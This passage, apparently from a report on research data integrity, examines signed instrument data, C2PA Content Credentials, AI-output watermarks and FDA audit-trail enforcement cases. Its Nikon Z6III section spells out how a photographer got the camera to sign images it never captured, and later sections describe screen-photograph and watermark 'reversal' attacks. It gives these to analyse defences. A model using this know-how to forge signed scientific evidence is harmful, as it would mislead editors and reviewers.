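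ClemHeyd's project page, *Verifiable Science on Modified PCR Machine*, describes the design. The $25,000 machine runs only with the manufacturer's Windows XP program and drivers, and new control software might have damaged its heating and optical systems. Heyd and Halili therefore kept the old program and moved it into a virtual machine, a PC simulated in software, on a small computer with a Zymbit security module. The virtual machine has no network connection, accepts no new software and returns to a known state every time it starts. Operators use an account that only lets them see and control its screen.

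Heyd and Halili state that they assume an operator can't tamper with results from inside this environment. They still plan to harden the Windows XP system further; Microsoft stopped supporting XP in 2014. The manufacturer's program is unmodified, so an operator who could label the samples and choose the threshold before can presumably still do both, and the signature will cover whatever labels and threshold they choose.

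Results leave the imitation PC through a virtual serial channel that carries data only outwards, so nobody can use it to send a doctored result back in. A program on the host computer signs each result as soon as it arrives. This leaves very little time to change the file, which was Frolov and Kravchenko's worry about hashing data after the measurement. The signature scheme, Ed25519, uses elliptic curves, so after the warnings of December 2026 anyone copying the design would do better to choose one of NIST's post-quantum schemes.

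The secret key is supposed to stay in the security module, a chip that signs on request without revealing the key. Hackaday's *Making A PCR Machine Crypto Sign Its Results* (2025) reports that it does. But one passage on the project's page says the module signs every result, while another says the host program signs them, "soon using the Zymbit secure element". If the key is still in an ordinary file on the host, anyone who gains control of that computer can copy the key and sign invented results elsewhere.

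The prototype also has no certificate yet. Heyd and Halili plan to set up their own issuer, but until they do, an outsider who receives a result and a public key cannot independently verify that the key belongs to this machine. They do not describe an outside timestamp either.

The host stores signed results in a directory that accepts new files but doesn't allow changes or deletions, and users can reach it only through a read-only account. Failed runs stay next to successful ones, which should make it harder for a laboratory to leave out results it doesn't like. But a reader sees them only if the laboratory grants access. The laboratory also owns the device that holds the directory, so it could replace the whole directory. Sending a hash of the directory to an outside service every day would make that harder.

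Tamper-evident resin seals the connections and access points. Without it, someone could unplug the PCR machine and connect a device that imitates its signals, and the software would sign the imitation. But a journal editor in another country can't inspect the resin and has to trust someone on site to do it.

The seals don't protect the sample. An operator can swap two tubes, or add some of the target DNA to one of them, and the machine will still accurately measure whatever is in the tube and sign the result. Heyd and Halili acknowledge this and intend the system for supervised laboratories that track who has handled each sample. They hope to add recordings of the procedure and checks of sample identity, though a barcode would not show whether someone had added something to the tube.

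One Hackaday reader pointed to a better safeguard that health services in the reader's country already use. They send copies of the same sample to several laboratories and compare the results. If one laboratory cheats, its result disagrees with the others. This is expensive for ordinary research, where the sample may be the only one of its kind, but it tests whether the result is correct, which a signature does not.

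### One system for every manufacturer

Heyd and Halili modified one model, and Cytiva's checker reads files from two of its own product lines. Jones studied whether a single system could cover the whole industry. Two of his nine interviewees, both experts in research infrastructure, confirmed that the workflow was technically sound. He concluded that the technology already exists and that organisation is the difficult part.

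The interviews also showed why a ban on altered images would fail. Every current or former researcher Jones spoke to had seen people manipulate images, and some had done it when they were junior because their laboratory accepted it. Nine hand-picked interviewees can't show how common this is, but their answers help explain why Jones's test of integrity, unlike his test of authenticity, allows changes that the authors declare, such as cropping a blot or raising its contrast. The system supplies a certified original whose signature software can check, but an editor still has to compare it with the published figure and decide whether the authors' description accounts for the differences.

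Someone also has to vouch for the keys of thousands of instruments from competing makers. Jones found lists that could be starting points for a central database, such as the Royal Microscopical Society's list of microscopy facilities in the UK, but they have no common format and software can't query them. He preferred a network of registries built on the Handle system, which also underlies DOIs.

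A Handle identifier has two parts, separated by a slash. For example, an imager might have the identifier 10.5555/imager-42. The checking software first looks up 10.5555 in a global registry to find the organisation responsible for it. It then requests the imager's certificate, which contains the public key, from that organisation. Universities, government agencies and national microscopy societies could each manage the records for the instruments they know. A working group of the Research Data Alliance, an international body that develops ways to share data, had already done much of the work on permanent identifiers for instruments. If the same registry held both the identifiers and the certificates, funders could also use it to see which research came from equipment they had paid for, which would give them a reason to help maintain the registry.

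Spreading the work among many registries also means trusting all of them. A careless registry could list an imager that doesn't exist, and signatures made in its name would then verify everywhere. The eMudhra case shows that browser makers can cut off a bad issuer within days, but scientific publishing has no equivalent of Google or Apple to make the decision. Jones left the rules to a future working group and recommended that several organisations host it jointly, so that it would not appear to serve any one of them.

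A blockchain would avoid this hierarchy. Jones considered that an advantage but rejected blockchains as too slow, energy-intensive and expensive. A blockchain can show that someone recorded a hash on a certain day, but not whether an imager or a laptop produced the file. Readers would still need trustworthy certificates stating which key belongs to which instrument.

### Why manufacturers wait

Instrument makers told Jones that they follow their customers. A representative of one microscopy company had watched community initiatives for "10 or 15 years" and said "still there are no standards". The representative wanted guidelines before the company considered investing. A product manager at a large microscopy company could imagine signing as a standard requirement, but only after journals and researchers had agreed on a specification, including what the metadata should look like. Journals,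 however, can hardly demand signed images while almost no instruments produce them.

Some makers have moved without a common standard, and they had customers who needed to convince a sceptical outsider. Cytiva first sold its tags as part of an optional licence for laboratories under drug regulation, where an inspector may ask how the company knows that nobody has altered a record. Hexagon Geosystems' *How to Secure Incident Scene Data with Digital Signatures* describes a similar feature in the Leica RTC360, a laser scanner that investigators use to map crime scenes, crashes and fires. Once someone has switched the feature on, the scanner hashes each scan immediately after capture, and the user can sign the whole job with a signature specific to the device. Hexagon sells this to people whose evidence a lawyer may challenge in court. (Its article also uses "digital signature" as another name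 for the hash value, so a careful buyer would ask Hexagon the same question as Cytiva.)

Journals could apply similar pressure, because they can refuse a paper. Cytiva's *Implementing integrity* suggests that journals recommend imagers compatible with its checker, which would help Cytiva's sales and steer authors towards one manufacturer. Jones thought neither researchers nor rival makers would trust a proprietary system. He wanted open-source checking software that works with every maker's files, so that an editor with blots from five makers' imagers would not need five programs.

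Another Hackaday reader suggested that manufacturers build the signing mechanism into their instruments but not hold the keys. This is a reasonable precaution, because a manufacturer that keeps copies of the secret keys can sign data as if it came from any customer's instrument, and so can anyone who breaks into its servers. A chip that generates its own secret key and never releases it avoids the problem, though the manufacturer still has to certify the matching public key.

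Researchers may be easier to persuade than instrument makers if the system helps them as well as the journals. A senior researcher told Jones that it would be "super useful" to trace a finished image back to the raw one, but wanted no extra administration. That is possible only if the instrument signs data automatically.

### The cost of making it compulsory

If journals began to require signed images, many older instruments that cannot sign would stay in use for years, and Jones warned that the rule could exclude researchers at less well-funded institutions. Some instruments could be upgraded cheaply, as Cytiva's free update for the ImageQuant 800 suggests. Heyd and Halili think their approach could extend to many kinds of equipment, however old. But someone would have to repeat the work for each model, then install and seal every unit, and the laboratories with the oldest machines are often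 the least able to pay for this.

An exemption for old equipment would protect these laboratories, but a fabricator could also use it by claiming to own an old imager. Suppose a journal receives 1,000 honest papers, 300 of them from laboratories whose instruments can't sign data, and 10 fabricated ones. If it rejects everything unsigned, it rejects all 10 fabricated papers but also 300 honest ones. If it allows exemptions, all 10 fabricated papers will be among the 310 unsigned ones it considers.

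The signatures would still help somewhat in that case. The editor could look for the 10 fabrications among the 310 unsigned papers, where they make up about 3%, instead of among all 1,010, where they make up about 1%. But this would put extra suspicion on 300 honest laboratories, most of them probably poorer than the rest, to catch 10 dishonest authors.

As a fallback, Jones proposed that institutions or other bodies run repositories that certify images on upload. He accepted that this is less secure, because the certificate shows only that the image hasn't changed since it reached the repository. If the laboratory uploads the file on the day of the experiment, the record shows that the image existed months before the paper, and a fabricator would have had to plan that far ahead. If it uploads everything the night before submission, the certificate adds almost nothing. A journal could therefore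 make early upload the condition for an exemption, so that a laboratory that can't afford a new imager would need only some time and an internet connection.

### What journals ask for now

In his Scholarly Kitchen article of March 2025, Jones described the image rules of several publishers, and none of the rules he listed calls for a signed file. Most call for the original image without cropping or editing:

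| Publisher or journal | What authors have to do |
|---|---|
| Wiley journals | Submit uncropped blots as supplementary data and keep the originals for five years |
| EMBO Press | Provide source files for a range of experiments, in a specified folder structure |
| PLOS | Put all original blot images into one PDF and place it in a repository linked to the article |
| *Journal of Biological Chemistry* | Be ready to provide raw images if asked |

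Nature Portfolio journals require unprocessed gel and blot images with the final accepted version of every life science paper, according to the rule that Cytiva quotes in its Japanese flyer. According to the sponsored Labroots article, many journals ask for proof of authenticity. That is true if it means raw images, but an unprocessed image is weaker evidence than a signed one, because anyone who can generate a convincing cropped blot can probably generate an uncropped one too.

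Raw images do give an editor something to compare with the figure. One editor told Jones that when readers question an image after publication, the original is usually very hard to track down. A five-year rule helps only with fairly recent papers. In the case of Eliezer Masliah, a director fired by the US National Institute on Aging, the image manipulation went back a quarter of a century.

Some of these rules would also make signatures unusable. Copying an image into a PDF generally changes its hash, so a signature made for the original file will no longer match. An author with a signing imager who followed the PLOS rule would lose the signature unless they also deposited the original file in a repository. Journals could fix this now by asking for the file exactly as the instrument wrote it. This would be almost no extra work for authors, and journals would have the signatures on file if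 they later decided to check them.

Editors have been cautious about asking for more. One editor, who already required original blots, warned Jones against "huge amounts of bureaucracy". A leader at a learned society said the society was moving slowly because its fields use so many kinds of data, and was starting by encouraging authors to post their source data.

### What became of the plan

Jones presented his proposals at an STM event after the report came out in December 2024, on a panel with people from Elsevier, the Bodleian Library in Oxford and Cytiva. A workshop followed in London in February 2025. By March he and his colleagues were gathering interested organisations and considering a pilot, in which a few publishers and institutions would certify data when it was collected and check it again when the manuscript came in for review. The pilot depended on finding enough interest and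 some funding.

A year later, in March 2026, STM closed the working group that dealt with image problems. STM's *Image Integrity Working Group* reports the closure but gives no reason, names no successor and doesn't mention the pilot, so it is unclear whether the pilot went ahead or another organisation took over the idea. The closure is weak evidence either way, because the group had mainly worked on other things: software that detects altered and duplicated images, a classification of how serious different alterations are, and guidelines on which ones to allow.

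Publishers have put a good deal of money into screening. For STM's *Safeguarding Scholarly Communication* (2026), consultants interviewed 18 specialists at 13 publishing organisations. Some large publishers have research integrity teams of more than 100 people. One publisher had screened over two million submissions with a new tool in eight or nine months. Another checks manuscripts on arrival, after revision and again before acceptance, using the image program Imagetwin and tools that look for signs of paper mills.

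This kind of screening has an advantage over signatures because it works on the papers that journals receive today, from any instrument and any country. Imagetwin and similar programs are good at finding copied images, even after cropping or rotation, but a newly generated blot has no earlier copy to find. At least one company, Proofig AI, sells a detector for AI-made images, but nobody had fully validated the accuracy of such tools when Jones wrote his report.

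Jones also suggested working with C2PA, because it already had a standard for signing news photographs. A reader of his 2025 article noted that none of the blot companies he mentioned had joined C2PA, but the photography divisions of several microscope makers had.

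## Content Credentials for scientific images

Content Credentials are the closest thing to a common format for signed images, and a journal that wanted signed blots could adopt them without developing its own format. Nikon, which makes microscopes as well as cameras, added them to a camera in August 2025. It withdrew the feature little more than a week later, after a photographer got the camera to sign a picture that its own sensor had not captured. Laboratory instruments could easily have the same flaw.

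### Building a credential for a blot

Suppose the blot imager follows version 2.3 of the standard (C2PA 2026). When it photographs the membrane on 3 March, its software first writes a set of assertions, which are labelled statements about the file. One might record that the imager created the file, another might give the exposure time, and a third might hold a small preview picture.

One assertion must contain a hash of the file. C2PA calls this a hard binding because it ties the credential to the file's exact bytes. The credential normally sits inside the file, so adding the hash would change the file and therefore its hash. To avoid this, the software leaves a gap for the credential, hashes everything outside the gap, and records where the gap is so that a checking program can skip the same bytes. In one of C2PA's examples, the gap starts at byte 9,960 and is 4,213 bytes long. Software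 may also leave the camera's ordinary metadata out of the hash, so the date shown in a picture viewer may not be protected.

Next, the software builds the claim, which lists the assertions with a hash of each, and signs it. It should get a trusted timestamp for the signature. The assertions, the claim and the signature together make up the manifest. If someone darkens a band, the file no longer matches the hash in the assertion. If they update that hash, the assertion no longer matches its own hash in the claim, and if they update the claim, the signature no longer verifies.

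The claim keeps two lists of assertions. The signer stands behind those on the "created" list, while the "gathered" list holds information from elsewhere, including anything that a person typed. For the blot, the lists might look like this:

| Assertion | List | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|---|
| The imager created this file | Created | The signer |
| Hash of the file outside the gap | Created | The signer |
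| Exposure time: 30 seconds | Created | The signer |
| "Lane 4: mouse without the gene" | Gathered | Only the researcher who typed it |

The last row matters most to a biologist, and the signature shows only that nobody has changed the label since signing.

On 4 March the researcher raises the contrast in a program that supports the standard. The program saves a new file containing the imager's manifest and a second manifest, which records the adjustment and names the imager's file as an "ingredient". Cropping the picture on 9 March adds a third manifest, so the finished figure contains its signed history.

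Only the newest manifest can be checked against the figure's bytes, because the older hashes belong to earlier versions of the file. The editor can confirm that the imager signed some photograph on 3 March, but has to rely on the editing programs' records that the figure came from that photograph. If there is a preview picture from the imager, the editor can roughly compare it with the figure by eye, but a proper check needs the original file.

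Later software may also delete some assertions from older manifests, for example to protect someone's privacy. It must record the deletion, and it may not delete the list of edits or the hash.

### Who counts as the signer

C2PA keeps a trust list for signers, and C2PA (2025) describes a second one for timestamp services. A program that checks a credential can return two kinds of good result. "Valid" means that nobody has altered the file or its credential, but the signer may be unknown. "Trusted" means that the signer's certificate also traces back to C2PA's signer list. Anyone can produce a valid credential with a home-made certificate, so a journal should require a trusted one.

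Since version 2.0, released in January 2024, C2PA has treated the signer as hardware or software rather than a person or organisation. A trusted credential on a blot would identify an imager or an editing program, and the researcher's name would be just another typed statement. Young and colleagues explain that newer certificates also reflect how secure the signing device is, so a checker could treat a key in a protected chip differently from one on an ordinary computer.

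### Which files it covers

The current version of Content Credentials is 2.4, according to C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (July 2026). It covers formats including JPEG, PNG and TIFF images, MP4 video, several audio formats, PDFs and Office documents. C2PA's format list for version 2.3 also includes DNG, a raw photo format, but no raw formats for laboratory instruments such as mass spectrometers or flow cytometers. TIFF is the most useful of these formats to a laboratory because many microscopes and imagers can export it, though an exported file is derived from the raw data.

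The standard offers ways around this. A manifest can be a separate file, and the simplest kind of hard binding works on any bytes, so an instrument maker could sign a raw file in its own format and keep the manifest beside it. One manifest can also cover a whole folder. C2PA's example is a folder of AI training data, but the folder could also hold a day's measurements. Someone would have to write the software, and the laboratory and the journal would have to keep the manifest with the data.

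Version 2.3 also added support for plain text, storing the manifest in invisible characters. A table of readings saved as text could carry a credential this way, although an analysis program that expects only numbers might fail to read the file.

### How the Nikon camera signed someone else's picture

Nikon added Content Credentials to its Z6III camera in a software update on 27 August 2025, mainly for media organisations and creators whose work has to be highly trustworthy. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* describes how the photographer Adam Horshack bypassed the feature within days.

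The camera has a multiple exposure mode that blends two pictures into one, and the first can be a raw file already on the memory card. Horshack owned two Z6IIIs and had turned on signing in only one. He used the other to photograph a graphic that read "Hacked by Horshack!". He then moved the memory card to the signing camera, selected that file as the first exposure and took the second with the lens cap on. He had set the camera to keep the lighter value of each pixel, so blending the first picture with a black one in effect copied it. The camera signed the result, and an online checking tool accepted it.

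Over the following weeks, he converted an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane into Nikon's raw format and got the camera to sign that too. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone*, the result was an exact digital copy of the AI picture, not a photograph of a screen.

Horshack got a valid signature without breaking the cryptography or having the secret key, because the camera's software signed the output of the blending step without checking where the inputs came from. The hash matched the file, the certificate was genuine, and the signature correctly showed that this camera had signed these bytes. Readers wrongly took the signature to mean that the camera had photographed the scene, and no calculation on the finished file could have exposed the error.

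Under the standard, the camera could have listed the imported file as an ingredient without a credential, and a careful reader would have known that part of the picture came from elsewhere. PetaPixel suggested that the camera refuse unsigned files in this mode, and Horshack suggested that it not sign multiple exposures at all.

Photographers would lose little if cameras refused to sign combined pictures, but laboratory software combines pictures routinely. Microscope software joins neighbouring views into one large image. Blot software may lay the photograph of the bands over another that shows the size markers, and some instruments subtract a stored background image. An operator who can choose the stored file could exploit the same weakness Horshack did. A safer instrument would sign each picture as it leaves the sensor and list the signed pictures as ingredients of the combined one. Heyd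 and Halili's modified PCR machine closes a similar gap by sending results out through a one-way channel.

### Taking the signatures back

Nikon confirmed the problem on 4 September and suspended the service. New users could no longer get certificates, but cameras that already had one could still sign images. According to heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication*, a camera lost this ability only once it connected to Nikon's cloud service, so a user who wanted to sign fakes could keep the camera offline.

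Later that month Nikon emailed registered users that it would invalidate every certificate issued between the launch and the suspension, and that credentials on their existing pictures "cannot be used as proof of provenance". Horshack had argued for this step. Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice* explains that pictures signed through the flaw would otherwise have kept passing verification even after Nikon fixed the camera.

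Trusted timestamps can keep older signatures valid after a key is stolen, but they did not help here because the cameras had the flaw from the first day, so honest photographers lost their proof just as Horshack did.

Even then, some checking tools accepted the forged pictures. C2PA's developer software can look up whether a certificate has been revoked, but the available tools did not do this by default. When Horshack forced the lookup, his pictures failed. He asked the maintainers of one popular tool, c2patool, to make the lookup the default. Nikon could not fix this itself because other people write the tools. The eMudhra certificates were also accepted after they were revoked, for much the same reason. A journal that plans to check credentials could first test its software on a picture with a revoked certificate, such as Horshack's pug image.

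The service has apparently not returned. It was still disabled in August 2026, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more* (2026). The list of changes in Nikon Rumors' October article, *Nikon Z6III firmware update version 2.01 released* (2026), doesn't mention signing.

### Photographing a screen

A camera without Nikon's flaw will still sign whatever is in front of its lens, including a fake displayed on a monitor. To counter this, Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* can check whether the camera saw a three-dimensional subject or a flat image on a screen, in addition to signing each picture. The check suits street scenes and faces, but it would be useless for the pictures that biology journals worry about most, because blot membranes and gels are flat. The service also covers only JPEGs and Sony's own raw files.

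InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) describes an iPhone 18 Pro mode that signs pixel data earlier in the process, at the sensor. Apple's servers then develop the picture and add Apple's signature. The scheme does not rely on C2PA's trust model, and it should leave little room for a trick like Horshack's. Software developers discussing the design still objected that someone could photograph a screen.

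Closed laboratory instruments may resist forgery a little better. A forger has to get the fake inside the box, under the instrument's own lighting and filters, and the signed settings limit what the picture can plausibly show. But many blot imagers record a faint glow in the dark, so a forger could use a tablet displaying a fake blot, which also gives off light.

### The Office of Research Integrity's advice

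The US Office of Research Integrity (ORI) oversees misconduct cases in research that the US Public Health Service funds. In ORI's *Forensic Tools for Content Provenance* it presents Content Credentials as one way for researchers to protect their data, and to defend themselves against false accusations. It also lists four limits, with a remedy for each:

| Limit | What ORI suggests |
|---|---|
| Online platforms strip metadata, and the credential goes with it | Send original, full-resolution files straight to journals or repositories that preserve metadata |
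| Adoption is incomplete: some instruments don't create credentials and some journals don't read them | Ask journals whether their submission systems check provenance |
| Someone can photograph an image and pass off the copy as original | Treat missing credentials with scepticism, and consider combining methods |
| A credential shows that someone made an edit but not why | Use credentials to help expert reviewers, not to replace them |

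Software can strip Content Credentials from an image without anyone intending it. In March 2025, an article in The Scholarly Kitchen recommended C2PA's approach to academic publishers. Its author had attached Content Credentials to the picture at the top and invited readers to check them. After publication he checked them himself and found that WordPress, the software behind the site, had removed them. The best he could do was add a note and a screenshot of what the credentials had shown, although anyone could fake such a screenshot.

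Adoption is a problem at both ends, and ORI's instructions illustrate the first. They explain how to switch on credentials in Photoshop, where they are off by default, and how to add them to up to 20 photos at a time on an Adobe website. Neither is a laboratory instrument, so a history that begins in Photoshop on 4 March contains no evidence about what happened at the imager on 3 March. Someone could open an AI-made blot in Photoshop, save it and get a genuine signature on a true record of the editing. A journal editor therefore has to check where the history begins as well as whether the signature is trusted.

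A manifest that records an increase in a blot's contrast doesn't show why someone made the edit. It may have made a faint band easier to see, or it may have hidden a band that contradicted the paper. A reviewer who sees the edit in the manifest can ask for the imager's file.

### Should a missing credential look suspicious?

ORI's remedy for copied images is an environment in which a missing credential "is viewed with skepticism and triggers further scrutiny". C2PA also advises caution with content that lacks credentials. Whether this makes sense depends on how many genuine images have credentials.

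Almost no images on the open web carry Content Credentials. The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which sets technical standards for news media, regularly collects images from websites and checks them for manifests. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* reports that 15 of 6,845 images had one in 2026, or 0.22%. Thirteen of these were valid. One of the other two had been altered after signing, which IPTC says usually happens when a delivery network recompresses an image, and the other had an expired certificate. Four of the 15 came from IPTC's own website.

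These figures don't separate images that never had credentials from images that lost them on the way, and images sent to journals may differ from images on news sites. They are still a useful guide to the size of the problem. Suppose a journal receives 10,000 honest images and 100 fabricated ones, and that 0.22% of the honest images and none of the fabricated ones have credentials. Fabrications make up 0.990% of all the images and 0.992% (100 out of 10,078) of those without credentials, so a missing credential is almost no evidence of fabrication. If 90% of the honest images had credentials, fabrications would make up about 9% (100 out of 1,100) of the images without them, and extra scrutiny would be reasonable.

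ORI's advice would therefore make sense if most instruments signed their files, but it is premature now. It could work earlier in one narrow case: if a journal knows that a particular imager signs every file, it could question any unsigned file said to come from that imager. The advice also offers no protection against a forger who photographs a fake with a signing camera, because the photograph gets a new, genuine credential.

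A credential does not by itself show that an image is a real photograph. OpenAI had signed six of the 15 images in the IPTC crawl, more than any other signer, and an editor who took a credential as proof of a real photograph would have been wrong about those six. The other signers were IPTC, Adobe and the design company Canva, and no camera maker had signed any.

Adoption looks much larger in C2PA's own account. C2PA (2026) announced in February that more than 6,000 members and affiliates had live applications of Content Credentials. By 14 May, 54 products from 31 companies had passed its programme for testing whether products follow the standard. More than 120 other companies had expressed interest, and there was a queue to join. Wersényi and Koech (2026) found only a few devices and applications available in their review of the technology, *Content Credentials*. These figures measure different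 things. The crawl comes closest to what a reader encounters, but the list of tested products would be more useful to a laboratory choosing an imager.

### Marks on AI output

Credentials on a real measurement are supposed to show that an instrument made it, while labels and watermarks on AI output are supposed to show that a machine generated it. A C2PA manifest can serve either purpose, and OpenAI's manifests record that an AI model made the picture. Such a label is lost as easily as any other metadata, and it helps only if people look at it. In 2023 critics attacked Adobe over AI-made pictures of the fighting in Gaza and Israel that were for sale. The pictures carried Content Credentials identifying them as AI-generated, but the Scholarly Kitchen article notes that nobody had thought to check.

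A watermark is harder to lose because it is part of the picture. Google's SynthID makes invisible changes to the pixels of an AI-generated image, and a detector can still recognise the pattern after cropping, resizing, heavy compression or a screenshot, according to ORI. OpenAI, Nvidia and the voice company ElevenLabs have adopted it. Google runs the detector, so an editor generally has to upload an unpublished figure to Google to check it. If the detector finds nothing, the image may be real or may come from a model that doesn't use SynthID.

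A positive result can also mislead. Young and colleagues warn of "reversal" attacks, which make real content look synthetic or synthetic content look real. For example, someone could run a genuine blot through an AI image editor, change almost nothing, and then cite the resulting watermark as evidence of fraud. An honest author who used such an editor to remove a scratch could face the same accusation.

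Young and colleagues favour combining a signed manifest with a watermark that leads back to it if the file has lost its own copy. Nikon and the news agency AFP have also worked on a watermark that cameras would add to real photographs. Watermarking is awkward for science because it alters the pixels, which in a laboratory image are the measurement. A fingerprint that survives small changes to an image is a better fit, because it leaves the data alone and can help someone find the original record. However, Young and colleagues consider this kind of fingerprint too unreliable for firm conclusions and too expensive at scale.

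The European Union's transparency rules now require AI companies to mark what their systems generate, which led Anthropic to watermark its models' text, as Masnick reported on the blog Techdirt in August 2026. The rules do not require anyone to attach credentials to real data, so laboratories can choose whether to sign their images.

Masnick worries that such marks could reveal the identities of people who need anonymity. He describes a scenario from the human rights group WITNESS in which a filmmaker gives her name and email address when she installs editing software that supports C2PA, and later wants to send footage to reporters anonymously. A junior researcher who sends a journal evidence of fraud in their own laboratory could face the same risk, and would need to know what identifying information the files contain before sending them.

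Marks on AI output would also miss much of the fabrication that worries physicists. Frolov and Kravchenko's false transmon data came from an ordinary program, and no image model drew its plots, so the plots had no generated pixels that could carry a watermark like SynthID.

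## Electronic lab notebooks and their audit trails

Researchers use laboratory notebooks to record details that a signed image of a blot doesn't show, such as who prepared the samples, why, and how many earlier attempts failed. Electronic lab notebooks are programs that replace the paper version, and most keep an audit trail, a log of who created, changed or deleted a record, and when. Laboratories that test medicines for the US market have been subject to a legal rule on audit trails since the 1990s, and government inspectors can visit and read the logs. University laboratories rarely get such visits, so they need stronger evidence than their notebooks' own logs to convince an outsider.

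### What US drug law asks for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines companies may sell in the United States, relying on test results from those companies and their contractors. Its rule 21 CFR Part 11 sets the conditions for accepting electronic records in place of paper. The current text is in *Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (1997) in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations.

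Most of the rule's detailed requirements apply to closed systems, the kind for which Cytiva designed its regulated imager. The software must keep a "secure, computer-generated, time-stamped" audit trail that records each entry, change and deletion independently of the person making it. A change must not hide the earlier value. The company must keep the trail at least as long as the record itself and let FDA read and copy it.

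An electronic signature under Part 11 is a person's approval of a record, and it need not be a digital signature. Signing takes two components, such as a username and a password, unless the system uses biometrics. The company must check each signer's identity and ensure that misusing someone's signature would take at least two people. These rules assume that a person makes every signature, so they fit badly with notebooks that AI agents write.

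A company can meet these requirements without any cryptography. Digital signatures appear in the rule only for open systems, where the people responsible for the records don't control access, and even there only "as necessary under the circumstances". In a closed system, a password prompt and a well-run database can be enough. Signatures must resist copying onto another record "by ordinary means", and someone who edits the database directly is arguably not using ordinary means.

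Part 11 therefore protects a company's records mainly against its own employees. FDA deals with dishonest companies by sending inspectors. According to FDA's guidance on the scope of the rule, companies complained that some readings of the requirements for audit trails and software testing would cost far more than anyone had foreseen and would discourage new technology. FDA then narrowed its reading of the rule.

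### Reading an audit trail

Suppose that a laboratory measures an impurity in a batch of tablets, and that the limit is 0.20%. The instrument draws a peak for each substance in the sample, and the area of the peak gives the amount. An invented audit trail for one day might look like this:

| Time | User | Action | Result before | Result after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02 | A. Khan | Measured batch 17 | none | 0.24% |
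| 10:31 | A. Khan | Redrew the line under the peak by hand | 0.24% | 0.18% |
| 14:10 | B. Lee | Signed as reviewer | 0.18% | 0.18% |

The customer's report gives 0.18%, which passes. The audit trail shows that the batch first failed and passed only after Khan moved the line that marks the bottom of the peak. Moving it can be justified, because software sometimes places the line badly when the signal is noisy. An inspector would ask to see both versions and ask Lee whether the reviewer's screen showed the first one.

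An audit trail helps only if someone reads it. *Comprehensive Data Manipulation*, from GMP Compliance, describes a Czech drug company, Interpharm Praha, whose laboratory staff had full access to the software that processed their results. More than 5,000 of the roughly 9,000 entries in its audit trail recorded deletions, peaks that staff had measured by hand, and similar interventions. The software had recorded the manipulation accurately, and FDA inspectors then used that record.

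Inspectors also compare the audit trail with other records. FDA's *Ava Inc* (2026), a warning letter to an Illinois drug maker, concerns an infrared spectrometer, which identifies a substance by the light it absorbs. The spectrometer's audit trail showed no activity from 23 to 30 September 2025, but the daily usage log and the test records listed tests on it in that period. An analyst told the inspectors that the system often crashed. A crash might have erased the entries, or the tests might never have happened, and these records alone don't show which.

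On Ava's other instruments, the inspectors found deleted files in the recycle bin and analysts with administrator rights that let them change and delete data. Staff also shared one username and password, which makes a log nearly useless even if nobody tampers with it, because every row has the same username.

They also found that analysts ran "trial injections", unofficial tests of a sample before the official one. In one case a trial result fell outside the permitted range, a later run passed, and the company reported only the pass. Its written procedure required staff to leave trial injections out of the raw data. This is the same problem as the forty blots, except that the instruments had kept traces of the unreported runs.

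Blot software for regulated laboratories keeps similar logs. In Thermo Fisher's *iBright Analysis Software*, an image stays "uncommitted" until its changes are in the audit log, and it locks once all the required people have signed. A user with permission can import an image from outside the secured system, or one with a gap in its history, after entering a reason. The log may be complete and accurate from that point on, even if nobody knows where the image came from. Thermo Fisher warns that the software doesn't guarantee compliance, which also depends on how the laboratory works.

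### Two garbage bags in Hyderabad

In August 2025 FDA inspected Tentamus India, a contract laboratory in Hyderabad that tests medicines for other companies. *Tentamus India Private Limited* (2026), FDA's warning letter, reports that as the inspection began, an investigator saw the firm trying to remove two large garbage bags. The bags held torn instrument results, unlabelled lists of numbers, and spreadsheets with handwritten notes. Some came from a study meant to show that a method for measuring impurities worked. The study's official records contained only handwritten values, because the original data were in the bags.

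The investigator found most of the other problems by watching people and comparing documents. On the first day, the laboratory manager was signing records and backdating them by more than five months, to 6 March. Staff had signed and dated five maintenance forms that were otherwise blank. Analysts wrote procedures and results in personal diaries, which the firm had no system for retaining. FDA had cited the firm for late record-keeping in earlier inspections.

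The laboratory tested a sample for microbes on 31 August 2023 and reported on 11 September that there were too many to count. It reissued the report on 30 September and again on 3 November, with the same sample and test date but a passing count. It had no investigation or paperwork to justify the change, and later told FDA that its customer had asked it not to investigate because the test was "for informational purposes only".

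Tentamus replied that the papers in the bags had nothing to do with drugs for the United States. It suspended the supervisor who had backdated records and promised retraining and an outside review. FDA called this response inadequate because the laboratory used the same procedures and equipment for every customer. FDA's letter of 3 March 2026 classed the drugs the laboratory had tested as "adulterated", a legal term that covers poor quality controls as well as bad ingredients. FDA asked for an independent review of all the failing results the laboratory had set aside since 2022, and for annual audits over at least two years. Until the laboratory corrects the violations, FDA may withhold approval of new applications that rely on it and refuse entry to drugs tested there.

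Trusted timestamps would have exposed the backdating, because an honest service would not have issued a March timestamp in August. They would not have helped with the diaries or the bags, because nobody can hash data that never enter the system. The change to the microbe count was already visible because the laboratory had kept both reports, and only the reason for it was missing.

FDA's requests to another contract laboratory would partly close this gap. According to FDA's *Auriga Research Pvt. Ltd* (2026), an investigator in Bengaluru found final microbe counts in summary reports even though the counts had been left blank on some of the raw data sheets. Among other things, FDA asked the firm for signatures from everyone who handles a sample and for time-stamped photographs of all the culture plates, which would let a reviewer repeat the counts.

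Some fabrication leaves every record looking normal. RAPS's *FDA uncovers significant data integrity concerns* reports that FDA found nearly identical results in different studies by Raptim Research, a contract firm in India. Raptim had recorded the results as coming from different skin donors, but FDA concluded that the firm had apparently reused samples from a single donor. A timestamp on every file would not have revealed the reuse. FDA could compare the results because it had several studies from the same firm, which a journal editor usually doesn't have.

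Enforcement was slow. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), FDA inspected Raptim in April 2023, wrote to it in August 2024 and set out its findings in another letter in March 2025. FDA continues to find such cases. Lachman Consultants' *Data Integrity in Device Submissions* (2026) reports that FDA sent letters to three medical device testing firms, concluding that they had copied another study's results or submitted invalid data.

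### How eLabFTW timestamps and signs an entry

eLabFTW is an open-source notebook that a university can run on its own server. Its developers explain its cryptography in eLabFTW's *Traceability and auditability*.

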